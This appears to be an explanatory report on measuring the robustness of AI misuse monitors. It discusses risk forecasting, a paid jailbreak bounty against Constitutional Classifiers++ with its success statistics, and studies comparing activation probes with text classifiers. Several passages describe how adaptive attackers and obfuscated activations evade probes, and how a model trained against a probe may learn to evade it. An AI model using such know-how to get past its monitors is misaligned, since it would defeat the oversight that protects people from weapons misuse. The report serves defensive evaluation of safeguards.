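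When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 in tests of chemical and biological misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. If a forecast of 2% is correct to within a factor of ten, the true value is between 0.2% and 20%, which is imprecise but much more informative than a test with no failures.

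A developer could apply the same method to a monitor by counting a harmful answer that raises no alarm as a failure. Jones and colleagues did not test this. They assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and their forecasts depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Their simulated attackers did not adapt, so the method predicts what happens when people send more of the same attacks, but not when they change their attacks in response to the monitor.

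### Paid attackers against Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers++ system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate text classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The system's refusal rate was 0.05% when it ran silently on live traffic for a month in December 2025.

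The attackers tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions and could earn up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack strategy as a high-risk success if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave. The table compares the final system with three earlier ones. The 95% intervals assume that successes occur independently.

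| System | Refusals in production | Attackers' queries | High-risk successes | Successes per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

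The refusal rates allow a rare comparison between a forecast and an outcome. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the rates in production were 0.073% and 0.038%. The WildChat forecast therefore overestimated refusals but had the right order of magnitude.

Misses cannot be compared this way. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only high-risk success took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a strategy that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail.

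### What few successes can bound

Attackers had the lowest success rate against the final system, but the intervals overlap widely. If the final system were as easy to attack as the oldest one, and the 14 successful attacks on the two systems were spread at random over their queries, the final system would have one success or none about 15% of the time.

One success in 198,000 queries is also not a miss rate, because most queries were steps towards a working attack rather than independent attempts. Once someone has a strategy that works, they and others can reuse it, and the success rate for the next query could be close to 100%. The monitor may also have missed many individual harmful answers that did not add up to a high-risk success.

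Hours of effort are a more natural unit. Suppose 100 people of similar skill later spend 40 hours each on the same system, and successes occur at a constant rate per hour. At the observed rate of one success in 1,736 hours, they would find 2.3 on average and have a 90% chance of finding at least one. But the 95% interval for the rate is so wide that the chance of at least one success could be anywhere from 6% to nearly 100%.

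A test in which no attack succeeds sets only an upper limit on the attackers' success rate. If successes occur at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which is below 5% when r is greater than about 3/T. The absence of universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours is good evidence that these attackers would find fewer than one per 580 hours. Anthropic would have needed about 114,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak to show, with the same confidence, that 4,000 hours of attacks had less than a 10% chance of producing one.

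Even these limits apply only to similar people with similar tools and incentives. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A constant hourly success rate is also doubtful when a jailbreak takes 30 hours to develop. A thousand people who each try for two hours might miss a jailbreak that one person could find in a month.

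The test can still show that attacks are not easy to find for people like the participants, but it cannot isolate the probe's contribution because the model's refusals and the text classifier also stopped attacks. The closest evidence on the probe is a static test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, in which a similar probe for Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks. That probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

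### Whether probes are sturdier than text classifiers

In *Activation Monitoring* (2024), Patel and Wang made an early case for probes. They found that probes withstood attacks better than text classifiers at every level of access they gave the attacker. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors, which suggested using them together.

Later results are less favourable. In their earlier study of monitors that need little compute, Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can evade activation probes. Aremu and colleagues compared a probe with two text classifiers at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe missed the fewest harmful responses in two of four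 families of attack that did not adapt to the monitor. Attackers who did adapt evaded all three monitors at least 79% of the time.

Some recent comparisons still favour monitors that read activations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, found that one such monitor reduced the success of nine of eleven attacks to nearly zero. The strength of this evidence for security depends on whether the attackers took the monitor into account. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) raises this caveat about its own promising results, which came from attacks not adapted to the probe.

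Determined attackers have defeated most published defences, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Training a model against a probe carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to evade the probe.

The evidence supports combining monitors more than it supports relying on probes. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports an attack on a probe that reduced its detection rate from 100% to 47.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The same attack hardly affected a text classifier, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. If the two monitors' misses were independent and either could raise an alarm, together they would detect 79% of these attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. All four detection rates are multiples of 1/40, so the test may have included only 40 attacks.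 The test also doesn't show that the text classifier is more robust, because the attack targeted only the probe. An attacker who knew about both monitors could try to evade both at once, and the 79% estimate doesn't account for that.

Aremu and colleagues propose making the monitor harder to copy. They fine-tune the language model so that its activations move towards a secret, randomly chosen direction when it gives a harmful response, and the monitor measures how closely the activations align with that direction. Attackers who knew everything except the direction had to practise on substitutes, and they evaded this monitor less than half as often as the others. The attackers could not query the deployed monitor, so the result does not cover services where attackers can tell from blocked answers which attempts raised an alarm.
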